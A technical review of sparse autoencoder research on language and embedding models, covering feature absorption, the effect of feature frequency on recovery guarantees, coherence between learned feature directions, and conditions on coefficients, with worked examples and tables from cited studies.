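For each category, the single latent and activation threshold that predicted it best on half of the data were scored on the other half. At every level of all three hierarchies, the average score was highest in SAEs with 65,536 or 131,072 latents.

The latent for words that start with "a" is the clearest case of a returning parent. For each of four two-letter beginnings, the table gives the share of words on which this latent was active in the SAEs for gemini-embedding-2.

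| Latents | Active per text | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the SAE with 2,048 latents, "ab", "ap" and "as" had their own latents, whose atoms contained a good deal of the "a" direction. This is the same pattern as the missing "short" in Gemma-2-2B. "ah" had no separate latent in the listed results, and the parent "a" latent was still active on every "ah" word.

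The return of parent features in the largest SAE is weaker evidence for the effect of width than it appears in the table. That SAE also had four times as many active latents, and the dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs had the same number. This is compatible with the theorem, which assumes that the dictionary can use as many atoms as the true one. But the experiment then shows that parents survive with enough active latents. It doesn't show that they disappear and return as width alone increases.

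### Two objectives

Dorrell's result and the theorem by Peng and colleagues are compatible because they concern different losses. An L1 penalty falls with every reduction in the coefficients, so absorption always lowers the loss, however many latents there are. Peng and colleagues minimize only the squared error, with a fixed limit on the number of active latents. If the limit is high enough for all the active features, representing a labrador with one latent instead of two doesn't reduce the error. If the limit is too low, merging a parent with its child frees a latent for another feature, so absorption can again lower the loss.

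In the 2024 toy experiment, all coefficients were 1, so a single atom could represent the parent and child exactly whenever they were active together. Peng and colleagues assume that coefficients vary freely, in which case one atom can't represent both without error.

Free variation also weakens the consequences of Dorrell's condition. Suppose the child is strong on some token while the parent is barely active. Shifting a tiny amount of the parent's direction into the child's atom would bring the parent's coefficient to zero on that token. The pair could then pass the pairwise test with learned features almost the same as the true ones. How much absorption an L1 penalty causes may therefore depend on how closely the strengths of parents and children are related. Neither paper measures this relationship in a language model.

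Dorrell found no strict parent-child pairs in his L1-trained SAE, whereas Peng and colleagues extracted 114,762 pairs from their TopK SAE with 131,072 latents for gemini-embedding-2. One chain leads from music to jazz to John Coltrane. The difference in counts is what one would expect from the SAEs' training objectives, but Peng and colleagues identified their pairs from correlations between activations, which may not amount to exact containment. The two SAEs also differ in width and in the kind of model they were trained on. Training L1 and TopK SAEs of several widths on the same activations would give a much better comparison.

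The difference in models matters because people use text embeddings to compare whole texts, while a language model's activations help to predict the next token. For the city experiment, Peng and colleagues had to embed questions such as "what continent is Paris in", because no SAE of any width reliably detected the continent without the question. They call language-model activations a natural next step. For now, the evidence on next-token activations comes mainly from Chanin and colleagues, who found absorption even in SAEs with 65,536 latents. Those SAEs may have had too few active latents, but raising that number (L0) also made their first-letter latents less precise.

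## Common and rare features

Text is about music far more often than about John Coltrane, but the classical recovery theorems assume that all features are about equally common. If k of the m atoms are active at once, the average atom is active with probability k/m, and the theorems require every atom's frequency to be within a constant factor of this average.

A single model can't strictly violate this condition, because some constant fits any finite list of frequencies. But a larger constant worsens the bounds on k and on the number of samples.

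### How the proofs use equal frequencies

The algorithm of Arora and colleagues decides whether three samples share an atom by counting the other samples connected to all three. The threshold for every atom is a tenth of the number of samples in which an average atom is active. An atom that is well over ten times rarer than average appears in too few samples to reach the threshold, so the algorithm misses it.

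Lowering the threshold helps only up to a point, because three samples with no atom in common also share some neighbors by chance. For m = 65,536 and k = 10, the proof bounds the probability of such a chance neighbor at about 1.4 in a million when two of the overlaps contain an atom each. An average atom has a frequency of 153 in a million, so one 100 times rarer would have a frequency of about 1.5 in a million, too close to that bound for the proof to separate it from the background.

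The rarest atom also determines how many samples an algorithm needs, since it can learn an atom only from samples that contain it. The alternating method that Arora and colleagues analyzed in 2015 needs about mk samples per step, ignoring logarithms. An average atom is active in k² of them, or 100 if k = 10. An atom 14 times rarer is active in about seven. Getting 100 examples of that atom would take 14 times as many samples, most of which would add nothing new about the common atoms.

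Theorists have started to relax the assumption that all atoms are equally common. *Convergence of alternating minimisation algorithms for dictionary learning* (2023) proves convergence when each atom has its own frequency, which is the first such result as far as its authors know. It leaves for future work noise and the case where most atoms converge but some don't. For the easier problem in which the atoms are known, *Submatrices with non-uniformly selected random supports and insights into sparse approximation* (2020) finds that common atoms should be more incoherent than rare ones. This makes sense because a common atom has more opportunities to interfere with the others.

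### An example with a million features

Suppose a model has a million features, an average of ten are active on each token, and a feature's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank (Zipf's law, a power law with exponent 1). The frequencies must add up to 10, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000,000 is about 14.39, so the feature of rank i is active on 10/(14.39 i), or about 0.695/i, of all tokens.

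| Rank | Share of tokens | Times active in a billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 695 million |
| 10 | 6.9% | 69 million |
| 1,000 | 0.07% | 695,000 |
| 69,500 | 0.001% | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00007% | about 700 |

If all features were equally common, each would be active 10,000 times. The rarest feature is only 14 times rarer than that, but 93% of features are rarer than average, and the 1,000 most common account for half of all activity.

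The common features may be a bigger problem than the rare ones. If features are independent, two random tokens share the most common feature 48% of the time and at least one feature 62% of the time. If all features were equally common, only one pair in 10,000 would share any. Knowing that two tokens share a feature is therefore much less informative when frequencies are this unequal.

To find an atom, the clustering algorithm needs to pick a connected pair of samples that share only that atom. It picks on the order of m log² m connected pairs, about 190 million in this example. But the rarest feature appears in both tokens of only one pair in two trillion, so the algorithm would almost certainly never pick such a pair.

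Common features also distort averages if coefficients are positive. If every active coefficient is 1 and the atoms are perpendicular, the average activation of tokens that contain a rare feature is that feature's atom plus every other atom multiplied by its frequency. The weighted sum of the other atoms has length 0.89, which turns the average 42 degrees away from the rare atom. If all features were equally frequent, this error would be 0.6 degrees. Subtracting the mean activation of all tokens removes the error if the features are independent.

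The example works only because k is small. With k = 100 and the same exponent, the formula would require the six most common features to be active on more than 100% of tokens. A model with that many active features could follow this power law in the middle of the ranking, but the curve would have to be flatter at the top.

### Measured frequencies

Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how often latents are active in three TopK SAEs for the second layer of Gemma-2-2B. The SAEs had about 16,000, 32,000 and 65,000 latents, with 64, 128 and 256 active per token. When the latents were ranked by frequency, the frequencies in the middle of the ranking roughly followed power laws with exponents of 1.00 to 1.20. The least common latents were rarer than these power laws predict.

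Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, found a slower decline in Gemma Scope SAEs. The last column of the table shows what each exponent implies for latents between ranks 100 and 10,000, assuming the power law holds over that range.

| SAEs | Exponent | Fall in frequency from rank 100 to rank 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Peter and Søgaard, 16,000 to 65,000 latents | 1.00 to 1.20 | 100 to 250 times |
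| Gemma Scope, 16,000 latents | 0.74 | 30 times |
| Gemma Scope, 32,000 latents | 0.57 | 14 times |

The paper by Michaud and colleagues writes the frequency of feature i as proportional to i^−(1+α) and concludes from the Gemma Scope slopes that α is about 0.5 to 0.7, which would make the exponent −1.5 to −1.7. But under this formula, a slope of −0.74 means α is −0.26. Because this step is confusing, the table uses the slopes themselves.

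Peter and Søgaard report R² values of 0.868 to 0.887 for their fits. These values are weaker evidence for a power law than they seem, because a list sorted by frequency always declines, and many declining curves look fairly straight on logarithmic axes. The steeper fall in the tail is also uncertain, because they measured the frequencies on only 100,000 tokens. In the example with a million features, 93% would be active less than once on average in a sample of that size.

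Michaud and colleagues also consider an estimate that doesn't require an SAE, though they call it highly speculative. If larger language models learn more features, starting with the most frequent, the rate at which loss falls with model size should indicate how quickly feature frequencies decline. Two published scaling laws would then give exponents of 1.07 and 1.34 for this decline.

### Whether latents show how common features are

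In both sets of measurements, the exponent was smaller for wider SAEs. The frequencies of a model's own features can't depend on an SAE's width, so at least some of these exponents must differ from the exponent for the features.

The average frequency of the latents equals L0 divided by the number of latents. The trainer of a TopK SAE chooses both, so the average contains no information about the model. All three of Peter and Søgaard's SAEs would have an average of 1/256, or 0.39%, on any data. Peng and colleagues point out a similar constraint on their own SAEs and present their frequency curves as descriptive evidence that can't identify atoms on its own.

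The shape of the distribution is less constrained, but several effects can distort it. Absorption makes common features look rarer, and in the toy experiment it made the parent feature look rarer by a fifth. Splitting can replace a common feature's latent with several rarer ones. Michaud and colleagues also note that an SAE may spread many latents over one feature that takes up several dimensions. When they trained an SAE with 24 latents on points around a circle, each latent covered its own arc.

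Other distortions make rare features look more common. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) reports that the most common tokens each get their own latent, while less common tokens share latents. A shared latent is active more often than any of the features it represents. Features without a latent, which are probably the rarest, don't appear in the measurements.

Text itself provides better evidence that the frequencies are very unequal. A feature that marks a single word, for example, must be as common as the word. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests SAEs on synthetic data, uses a Zipf distribution by default because concept frequencies in natural data follow power laws. The exponent that would describe all the features together is harder to determine, especially since many of them may have no simple counterpart in the text.

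### A guarantee for the most common atoms

Peng and colleagues prove a recovery theorem that doesn't assume equal frequencies. Instead of promising the whole dictionary, it promises the most common atoms, and more of them as the SAE gets wider. Write w for the number of latents, pᵢ for the frequency of the atom of rank i, and T(w) for the total frequency of all atoms beyond rank w:

T(w) = p_(w+1) + p_(w+2) + … + p_m.

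For any desired accuracy, there is a constant C such that the SAE recovers every atom with

pᵢ ≥ C · T(w).

C doesn't depend on w or m. Recovery here means that some learned atom points in nearly the same direction as the true one, and that some latent exceeds a suitable threshold on nearly the same inputs where the feature is active.

The conditions on coefficients, active latents and squared error are the same as in the theorem about parents and children. Exactly k atoms must also be active in every input, and no atom's presence may make another's nearly certain, which excludes strict parent-child pairs.

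The tail appears in the condition because it limits the SAE's error. A dictionary of the w most common atoms makes mistakes only on inputs that contain a rarer atom, so its error is at most of order T(w). The trained SAE's error can be at most a constant factor larger. If the SAE represented a common atom i badly, it would have a substantial error on many of the inputs that contain this atom, contributing an error of order pᵢ. That would exceed the limit when pᵢ is much larger than T(w).

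The harder part of the proof is showing that low reconstruction error implies recovery of individual atoms. Peng and colleagues show that if an SAE reconstructs combinations of k true atoms well, some set of k learned atoms must span nearly the same subspace as those true atoms. They then find single atoms where these subspaces intersect.

In the example with a million features, the theorem guarantees nothing for an SAE of ordinary width. With 65,536 latents, the atoms beyond that rank have a total frequency of 1.89, so an average token contains almost two of them. The most common atom has a frequency of only 0.695. Even if C is 1, the SAE would need about 368,000 latents for the theorem to guarantee that one atom, and about 999,000 for it to guarantee 1,000 atoms.

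For exponents α above 1, the number of guaranteed atoms grows in proportion to w^(1 − 1/α). The table sets C to 1 and assumes that the power law continues indefinitely.

| Exponent | Growth with w | Atoms guaranteed at 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | None | 0 |
| 1.2 | w^(1/6) | 1 |
| 1.6 | w^(3/8) | 46 |
| 2.0 | w^(1/2) | 256 |
| 2.4 | w^(7/12) | 742 |

Doubling the number of guaranteed atoms takes 64 times as many latents at an exponent of 1.2, the highest that Peter and Søgaard measured. The Gemma Scope exponents are even worse. With an exponent of 0.74 and a million features, the features beyond rank 65,536 have a combined frequency about 71 times that of the most common feature.

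The guarantee depends most on the rarest features, which are also the hardest to measure. If the steep fall in Peter and Søgaard's data reflects real features, the tail is smaller than these calculations assume, but this would help only a little. If the exponent were 1 and there were no features beyond rank 100,000, an SAE with 65,536 latents would be guaranteed to recover only two atoms.

### Recovery beyond the guarantee

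Peng and colleagues say that their bound is probably not tight, and they ran simulations to see how much better SAEs do. They generated data in 512 dimensions from 4,096 random atoms, with eight active at a time, and varied the exponent from 0.8 to 2.4. They applied the exponent to the weights for drawing the supports, which avoids frequencies above 100%. They trained TopK SAEs of different widths and measured the lowest position in the ranking down to which each SAE recovered at least 90% of the atoms.

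The SAEs recovered a much larger fraction of the atoms than the theorem guarantees. In the simulations with an exponent of 1.6, between 93.6% and 96.1% of an SAE's latents also had a counterpart with similar activations in every wider SAE. With C set to 1, the theorem would guarantee recovery of only about 25 atoms for 2,048 latents. Agreement between SAEs isn't the same as recovery, but a gap this large suggests that the guarantee is of little use for predicting what SAEs can do on such data.

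One likely reason is that the theorem covers every dictionary with a low enough error, including ones that training would probably never produce. But the simulated data have random atoms, known sparsity and independent coefficients, so the simulations don't show that SAEs would exceed the guarantee by as much on a language model.

The theorem also predicts that common latents are more likely to reappear in wider SAEs. Peng and colleagues tested this on their two embedding models, using SAEs with 16,384 to 65,536 latents. In about 80% to 92% of comparisons between a latent that reappeared in every wider SAE and one that didn't, the one that reappeared was more common. The relationship was weaker in the narrowest SAEs.

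A similar test compared SAEs trained on different collections of text. Latents with a match in the other SAE tended to be common in both collections.

These results fit the theorem, but a simpler explanation doesn't involve true atoms. Rare latents have fewer training examples, so their directions should vary more between SAEs. A comparison with k-means clustering, which assigns each text to one of a fixed number of groups, is somewhat more informative. As the number of clusters increased, the clusters became smaller overall. Wider SAEs instead kept a similar number of common latents and added rarer ones, as expected if they learn features in order of frequency.

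### How large a dictionary a rare concept needs

In 2024, Anthropic had already reported a link between frequency and dictionary size in SAEs trained on its model Claude 3 Sonnet. According to Michaud and colleagues' summary of the finding, SAEs learn features for concepts roughly in order of how often the concepts occur. The LessWrong post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* attributes to Anthropic the rule of thumb that a feature that occurs once in a billion tokens requires about a billion latents.

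The example with a million features gives a similar rule. If an SAE with w latents learns the w most common features, the rarest of them has a frequency of 0.695/w. If the same law covers a billion features, with ten still active per token, the 0.695 falls to about 0.47. The SAE would then need about 470 million latents to learn a feature that occurs once in a billion tokens.

The rule depends heavily on the exponent α. For a concept that is ten times rarer, the SAE must be 10^(1/α) times as wide. That factor is 10 when α is 1, but about 7 when α is 1.2, 22 when it is 0.74 and 57 when it is 0.57.

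Michaud and colleagues explain the order of learning with a simple model. It assumes that the features are perpendicular, that each has a coefficient of 1 when active, and that each latent represents only one feature. Giving feature i a latent lowers the loss by pᵢ(1 − λ), where pᵢ is the probability that the feature is active and λ is the sparsity penalty. A set of w latents therefore lowers the loss most when assigned to the w most common features.

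The order can break down if some features take up several dimensions. An SAE may then lower its loss more by adding latents to a common multidimensional feature than by learning a rare feature. In one simulation by Michaud and colleagues, an SAE with 100 million latents learned only 3 million features. But this problem arises only if the loss keeps falling as the common feature gets more latents. When they trained SAEs on toy features that also varied in strength, extra latents stopped helping after about two per dimension. They leave open which case applies to language models.

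A wide enough SAE also needs enough text to learn rare concepts. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used 500 million tokens for each of their SAEs. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would probably not appear in that much text, and collecting 1,000 examples of it would take about a trillion tokens.

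## How close feature directions lie to each other

The conditions on sparsity, co-occurrence and frequency concern when atoms are active. Incoherence concerns where they point. Because atoms have length 1, the inner product of two atoms is the cosine of the angle between them, and μ is √n times the largest such cosine. With all constants set to 1, the limit of √n/(μ log n) on k is therefore the same as

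1 / (largest cosine × log n).

For n = 768, a single pair of atoms with a cosine of 0.15 lowers this limit to one active atom, no matter how well separated the other pairs are.

### Four measures

A dictionary can score well on one measure of closeness and badly on another. The last column gives each measure's approximate value for 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions.

| Measure | Definition | Random directions |
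|---|---|---|
| Largest pairwise cosine (mutual coherence) | Largest absolute cosine between any two atoms | 0.22 |
| Mean largest cosine per atom | Absolute cosine between an atom and its nearest neighbor, averaged over all atoms | 0.16 |
| Cumulative coherence (Babel function) | Largest sum of absolute cosines between one atom and r others | Over 7 for r = 64 |
| Restricted isometry constant | Smallest δ for which ‖Ax‖² lies between (1 − δ)‖x‖² and (1 + δ)‖x‖² for every x with at most s nonzero coefficients | At least 0.75 for s = 80 |

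The cosine of two random directions in n dimensions is roughly normal with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√n. The largest of m such cosines is about √(2 ln m) standard deviations above zero, so the nearest of m random directions to a given direction has a cosine of about √(2 ln m / n) with it. Quadrupling the dictionary width m to 65,536 raises this value only from 0.16 to 0.17. The whole dictionary has about m²/2 pairs, so the largest cosine between any two of its directions is about √(4 ln m / n).

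Adding a copy of one atom would raise the largest pairwise cosine to 1 but hardly change the mean largest cosine per atom. Both measures would look normal if every atom had a cosine of 0.15 with 1,000 others. But the Babel function, which is the largest sum of absolute cosines between one atom and r others, would be 150 for r = 1,000, compared with a little over 80 for random directions. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) uses the Babel function for this reason.

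The restricted isometry property concerns combinations of atoms that nearly cancel, which pairwise cosines can miss. The atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) have no cosine above 0.8, but 0.6a₁ + 0.8a₂ − a₃ = 0, so δ is at least 1 for s = 3. If δ is below 1 for s = 2k, two different codes with k atoms each can't produce the same activation, because their difference has at most 2k nonzero coefficients and no nonzero vector of that kind maps to zero. Mendoza-Smith (2026) points out in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* that certifying the property for a given dictionary is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known for large dictionaries.

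Guarantees that use only pairwise cosines are very conservative. Orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) finds coefficients when the atoms are known. It picks the atom with the largest inner product with the activation, refits the coefficients, and repeats on the remainder. Its standard guarantee requires the number of active atoms, k, to be below (1 + 1/largest cosine)/2. For 4,096 random atoms in 768 dimensions, this allows two active atoms. Nelson and colleagues ran OMP with about 40 active atoms on dictionaries that their best SAE had learned from data of this kind. For two separately trained dictionaries, OMP chose almost the same atoms, with an overlap of 0.997 (the number of shared atoms divided by the number in either set).

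### Cosines in trained SAEs

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, trained TopK SAEs on 30 models, including six language models from the Llama 3.2, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. The average absolute cosine over all pairs of learned atoms fell as the model's dimension increased, for SAEs with 8,192 and with 16,384 latents. The same average for the models' raw vectors did not fall.

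A decrease in the cosines between feature directions as dimension grows is weak evidence for the assumption that every cosine is much smaller than 1/k, where k is the number of active latents. Random directions show the same decrease, with an average absolute cosine of √(2/(πn)) in n dimensions. This average is 0.023 at Gemma-3-1B's dimension of 1,152 and 0.014 at Llama-3.2-3B's 3,072. With 128 active latents, 1/k is 0.008, so even random directions would violate the assumption.

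The average similarity over all pairs is also a poor way to detect close pairs. A dictionary of 16,384 atoms has 134 million pairs, so 10,000 pairs of identical atoms would raise the average by less than 0.0001.

The average cosine also doesn't show whether the spectral norm condition holds, because many atoms can lean toward one direction while their pairwise cosines stay small. Anyone with an SAE's decoder weights can calculate the spectral norm directly and compare it with the value for random atoms, which is about 5.6 for 16,384 atoms in 768 dimensions.

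Nelson and colleagues measured closeness among the 80 latents with the largest encoder outputs on a given token, twice as many as the SAE could activate. They used activations from layer 12 of Pythia-160M. Their score is equivalent to summing the squared cosines between each latent's atom and the other 79, then averaging these sums over the 80 latents. For random directions, it would be 79/768, or 0.103.

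A TopK SAE with 4,096 latents scored 0.183, which corresponds to a root-mean-square cosine of 0.048, compared with 0.036 for random directions. The competing atoms are closer than random directions, but the score doesn't show how the closeness is distributed. All 80 atoms could be slightly closer, or three pairs of identical atoms could account for the whole excess.

### What a high cosine can mean

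Two learned atoms may be close because two true atoms are, but there are other explanations. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves that the cosine between two latents' atoms places no constraint on how often the latents are active together. Two latents can have identical atoms and never be active together, or have perpendicular atoms and always have proportional activations. The cosine also doesn't determine the latents' effect on the model's output, since later layers can respond in the same way to perpendicular directions.

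Feature splitting can produce the first case. In an idealized model by Suvorikova and colleagues, several latents divide up the inputs of one broad latent and all keep its direction. The cosine between any two of them is therefore 1, even though the underlying feature has only one atom.

Absorption produces intermediate cosines. Suppose a parent and child have perpendicular true atoms a_p and a_c, and the parent's coefficient is c times the child's whenever the child is active. A latent that absorbs the parent then represents both with the direction a_c + c·a_p, which has length √(1 + c²). Dividing by this length gives

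cosine with the child's true atom = 1/√(1 + c²)

cosine with the parent's true atom = c/√(1 + c²).

If two children with perpendicular atoms absorb the same parent with the same c, their latents have a cosine of c²/(1 + c²).

| c | With the child's atom | With the parent's atom | Between two such children |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
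| 2 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.80 |

Chanin and colleagues' toy experiment on absorption corresponds to c = 1. Their "short" latent in Gemma-2-2B is closer to the first row, because its atom had a cosine of 0.12 with the classifier's direction for an initial "s". The nearest of 16,384 random directions in that model would have a cosine of about 0.09. A search for unusually close atoms could therefore miss absorption, even when the absorbing latent activates strongly enough to carry the parent's information.

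Many latents with similar directions can also represent a single curved feature. If 24 latents are evenly spaced around a circle, neighbors have a cosine similarity of 0.97.

Checking which latents are active together only partly distinguishes these explanations. It rules out an ideal split when two close latents are often active together. But splitting, absorption and curved features can all produce close latents that are rarely active together.

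Low cosines between learned atoms are also ambiguous. An ordinary SAE encoder computes all its coefficients in one step, which is reliable only if the atoms overlap little. Costa and colleagues argue that such SAEs therefore tend to learn nearly perpendicular atoms. If so, the separation between learned atoms may reflect the encoder's limits more than the directions the model uses.

### Whether only co-active atoms need to be separated

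Closeness does the most harm when atoms are active together. When two atoms with a cosine of 0.99 (about 8 degrees apart) are both active, noise changes the estimated difference between their coefficients ten times as much as it would for perpendicular atoms. If only one is ever active at a time, the activations lie along two separate lines, and someone who knows the atoms can tell which is active as long as the noise is below about 7% of the coefficient.

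Nelson and colleagues proposed a relaxed isometry condition, called approximate RIP, for this reason. The usual condition covers every group of 2k atoms, and a dictionary of 4,096 atoms has about 10^170 such groups when k = 40. Approximate RIP covers only the groups formed by combining the supports of two independent inputs. Two supports are needed to test whether two different codes could produce the same activation.

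The relaxed condition still requires any two atoms that are ever active to have a cosine of at most δ, even if they never occur in the same input. When two inputs are drawn independently, one atom will sometimes be in the support of the first and the other in the support of the second. Applying the condition to those two atoms alone gives the bound. The relaxation only exempts larger groups of atoms that never arise from two observed supports.

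### The same atoms with different codes

Nelson and colleagues also prove that two SAEs with the same atoms can assign different coefficients to the same input. They construct a dictionary for which every SAE encoder has an alternative that reconstructs equally well but uses different latents on some inputs.

The construction starts with k perpendicular atoms and adds two more in the plane of the last two:

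(e₁ + κe₂)/√(1 + κ²) and (κe₁ + e₂)/√(1 + κ²),

where e₁ and e₂ are the two original atoms in that plane and κ is between 0 and 1. Either pair can produce any point in the plane, so an encoder can switch between them without changing the reconstruction. Any remaining atoms also lie in the space spanned by the first k.

This dictionary is extreme because, with k = 40, it could reconstruct only 40 of Pythia-160M's 768 dimensions. The alternative codes may also need negative coefficients, which a ReLU SAE can't produce. The theorem shows that stable atoms don't guarantee stable codes, but it doesn't show that trained SAEs have this problem.

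Their positive theorem says that two SAEs must nearly agree on both atoms and codes, up to order and sign, under four conditions:

1. Both SAEs reconstruct almost every activation with a small error.
2. Both satisfy approximate RIP.
3. The supports are rich enough. For every latent, two independent inputs must sometimes share that latent and no other. For every pair of latents, two inputs with no latents in common must sometimes contain one each.
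4. The coefficients are diverse enough. For each support of k latents, they must fill some region of k-dimensional space with positive probability.

The differences between the two SAEs shrink to zero as the reconstruction error does. In the experiments on Pythia-160M, the average squared error was between 0.148 and 0.179 for activations scaled to length 1, well above the theorem's limit of zero.

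A strict parent-child pair violates the third condition, because two inputs that share the child also share the parent. A latent that is active on every input violates it too. But the conditions apply to the SAE's latents, not to the model's features, and absorption turns off the parent's latent when the child is present. Two SAEs could therefore satisfy the theorem's conditions and agree on absorbed latents. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that their result doesn't establish that SAEs recover a true dictionary.

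The fourth condition excludes coefficients that are always 1. It replaces a weaker condition that Nelson and colleagues found insufficient while formalizing the proof in Lean, a computer proof checker, after their paper had been accepted. The original condition required one varied batch of codes for each support, but the proof requires that variety among inputs that also share a support in the second SAE.

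### Measured isometry and stability

Nelson and colleagues added their closeness score to the training loss to encourage approximate RIP. The score is the average squared difference between each eigenvalue of D_SᵀD_S and 1, where D_S contains the 80 selected atoms. Estimating it with random vectors takes little computation.

But the score can be low even when the condition fails completely, because δ depends on the largest deviation, not the average. If one of the 80 eigenvalues were zero, δ would be at least 1, but that eigenvalue would add only 0.0125 to the score.

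The table shows their results on Pythia-160M. After the latents of two separately trained SAEs are matched, code overlap is the number active in both divided by the number active in either. The last column uses OMP instead of the SAE's encoder to choose the latents.

| SAE | Closeness score | Squared error | Code overlap, encoder | Code overlap, OMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.183 | 0.166 | 0.398 | 0.350 |
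| Negative coefficients allowed | 0.183 | 0.177 | 0.631 | 0.398 |
| Also with the closeness penalty | 0.114 | 0.179 | 0.526 | 0.472 |
| Also with a five-step encoder | 0.132 | 0.148 | 0.375 | 0.343 |

The penalty brought the score close to the value for random directions. The penalized SAE had more stable codes than an ordinary TopK SAE. But allowing negative coefficients without the penalty had raised the overlap to 0.631, and adding the penalty lowered it.

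With OMP, the penalty raised the overlap from 0.398 to 0.472. The atoms agreed slightly less between runs (a mean cosine of 0.858 instead of 0.873), so better separation plausibly explains the gain. This is reasonable evidence that separation makes sparse coding more repeatable, but it doesn't show that the encoder's codes, which people normally use, become more stable. On DINOv2, a vision model, the penalty did raise the encoder's overlap, from 0.524 to 0.585.

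### Matching pursuit with close atoms

Another approach keeps close atoms in the dictionary and changes how the encoder selects among them. MP-SAE, by Costa and colleagues, uses matching pursuit, which works like OMP but subtracts each atom's contribution without refitting the earlier coefficients.

In the earlier example, the activation was (1.2, 1.6) and the atoms were (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). A TopK encoder with two active latents and inner products as coefficients selected (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1), which made the second coordinate of the reconstruction too large. Matching pursuit selects (0.6, 0.8) with a coefficient of 2, which reconstructs the activation exactly, so it needs no second atom.

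After each step, the remainder is perpendicular to the atom just chosen. If another atom has a cosine of 0.99 with that one, its inner product with the remainder is at most 0.14 times the remainder's length, so the encoder is unlikely to pick it next.

Costa and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, using 1,000 latents with 10 active. MP-SAE learned a dictionary with a higher Babel function than ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, but the atoms it selected for each image had a lower Babel function. Among the other four, ReLU had the highest values and TopK the lowest, for whole dictionaries and for selected atoms. Costa and colleagues also compared SAEs on four vision models, but the appendix text and the figure caption give opposite results for closeness.

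These experiments show that a dictionary can contain close atoms without using them together. The subtraction step discourages selecting close atoms together regardless of the data, so the results are not evidence that the true features of an image are well separated when active together. They also don't establish how close the atoms would be in a language model, because all the tests used images.

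Choosing atoms one at a time is also slow. In Mendoza-Smith's tests on language-model activations, OMP processed about 13,000 tokens per second, compared with 1.8 million for a trained encoder.

### The cost of imposing separation

On Pythia-160M, adding the closeness penalty to the SAE that already allowed negative coefficients raised the squared error only from 0.177 to 0.179. It barely changed the language model's loss when the model ran on reconstructed activations, and it added negligible training time. However, the penalty is a mistake if the true atoms are close together, because it forces the learned ones apart.

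One synthetic test by Nelson and colleagues suggests that this can happen. They drew the true atoms from clusters, so many were close together. The penalty lowered the simpler SAE's closeness score from 0.229 to 0.095, slightly below the value for random directions, and raised its code overlap from 0.393 to 0.497. But the SAE with the five-step encoder, trained with the same penalty, had a closeness score of 0.230, a much lower error and an overlap of 0.873. This suggests that the true atoms score about 0.23. If so, the penalty made the simpler SAE more repeatable but separated its atoms too much.

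Mendoza-Smith restricts atoms more directly, mainly to save storage. Before training, he randomly chooses d coordinates for each atom and fixes the rest at zero. With 4,096 atoms, 512 dimensions and d = 7, about 91% of pairs share no coordinates and are exactly perpendicular. But about 450 pairs would share three coordinates, which gives a cosine of 0.43 if all the entries are equal. The largest cosine among dense random atoms would be about 0.25. So the restriction can lower the average cosine while raising the largest one.

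It also reduces accuracy considerably. The table shows the share of the language model's performance that reconstruction preserves, where 0 means replacing the activation with zeros and 1 means leaving it unchanged. All the SAEs have 64 active latents.

| Model | Ordinary SAE | d = 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, layer 3 | 0.947 | 0.817 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, layer 12 | 0.983 | 0.828 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, layer 12 | 0.958 | 0.608 |

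The restricted SAEs also use the same weights for encoding and decoding, so the fixed zeros may not account for the whole loss. Replacing the encoder with OMP raised the Llama figure from 0.608 to 0.726, so the encoder caused part of the loss.

Mendoza-Smith proves that codes are unique if any 2k atoms together use enough different coordinates and each atom spreads its weight evenly enough over the coordinates it uses. He offers this as motivation for the design, not as a guarantee for his experiments. For Pythia-70M with d = 50 coordinates per atom, the condition can't hold, because 128 atoms would need far more than the 512 coordinates available. With d = 7, it could hold only if the seven entries of each atom were almost equal in size.

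## Sizes and signs of feature coefficients

The recovery theorems restrict the coefficients as well as the atoms and their supports. The main theorem of Arora and colleagues places four conditions on the coefficients.

1. **Bounded above.** No coefficient exceeds a constant C in absolute value. The unwanted terms in the inner product of two samples can grow with C². If the largest coefficients are ten times the smallest, the limit on k can fall by a factor of 100. The averaging step also needs C² times as many samples.
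2. **Bounded away from zero.** Every active coefficient is at least 1 in absolute value. A feature with a coefficient of 0.1 in two samples adds only 0.01 to their inner product, which is too little to detect.
3. **Mean zero.** The coefficient of an active feature averages zero, so positive and negative values must balance.
4. **Independent given the support.** The size and sign of one active coefficient do not help to predict those of another.

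The third condition is the oddest one for a language model, because a text can be more or less French, but it is hard to say what a negative amount of French would be. The codes of an SAE with ReLU latents are never negative, so they violate this condition for any model.

### Why the mean matters

When two samples share no atom and their coefficients are ±1 with random signs, their inner product has a standard deviation of at most kμ/√n. The inner product is a sum of k² terms, each with variance at most μ²/n. Any two terms include a coefficient that appears in only one of them, so their product averages zero and the variances add up to at most k²μ²/n.

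If every coefficient is +1, terms in the sum cancel only when the inner products between atoms differ in sign. In a random dictionary, about half of these inner products are negative, so the sum is still only about k/√n. All-positive coefficients cause harm when the inner products are also mostly positive. If every pair of atoms has an inner product of +μ/√n, the sum is exactly k²μ/√n for every pair of samples.

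This bias exceeds the algorithm's threshold of 1/2 at a much smaller k than the random spread does, so the limit on k falls from about n^(1/2) to n^(1/4).

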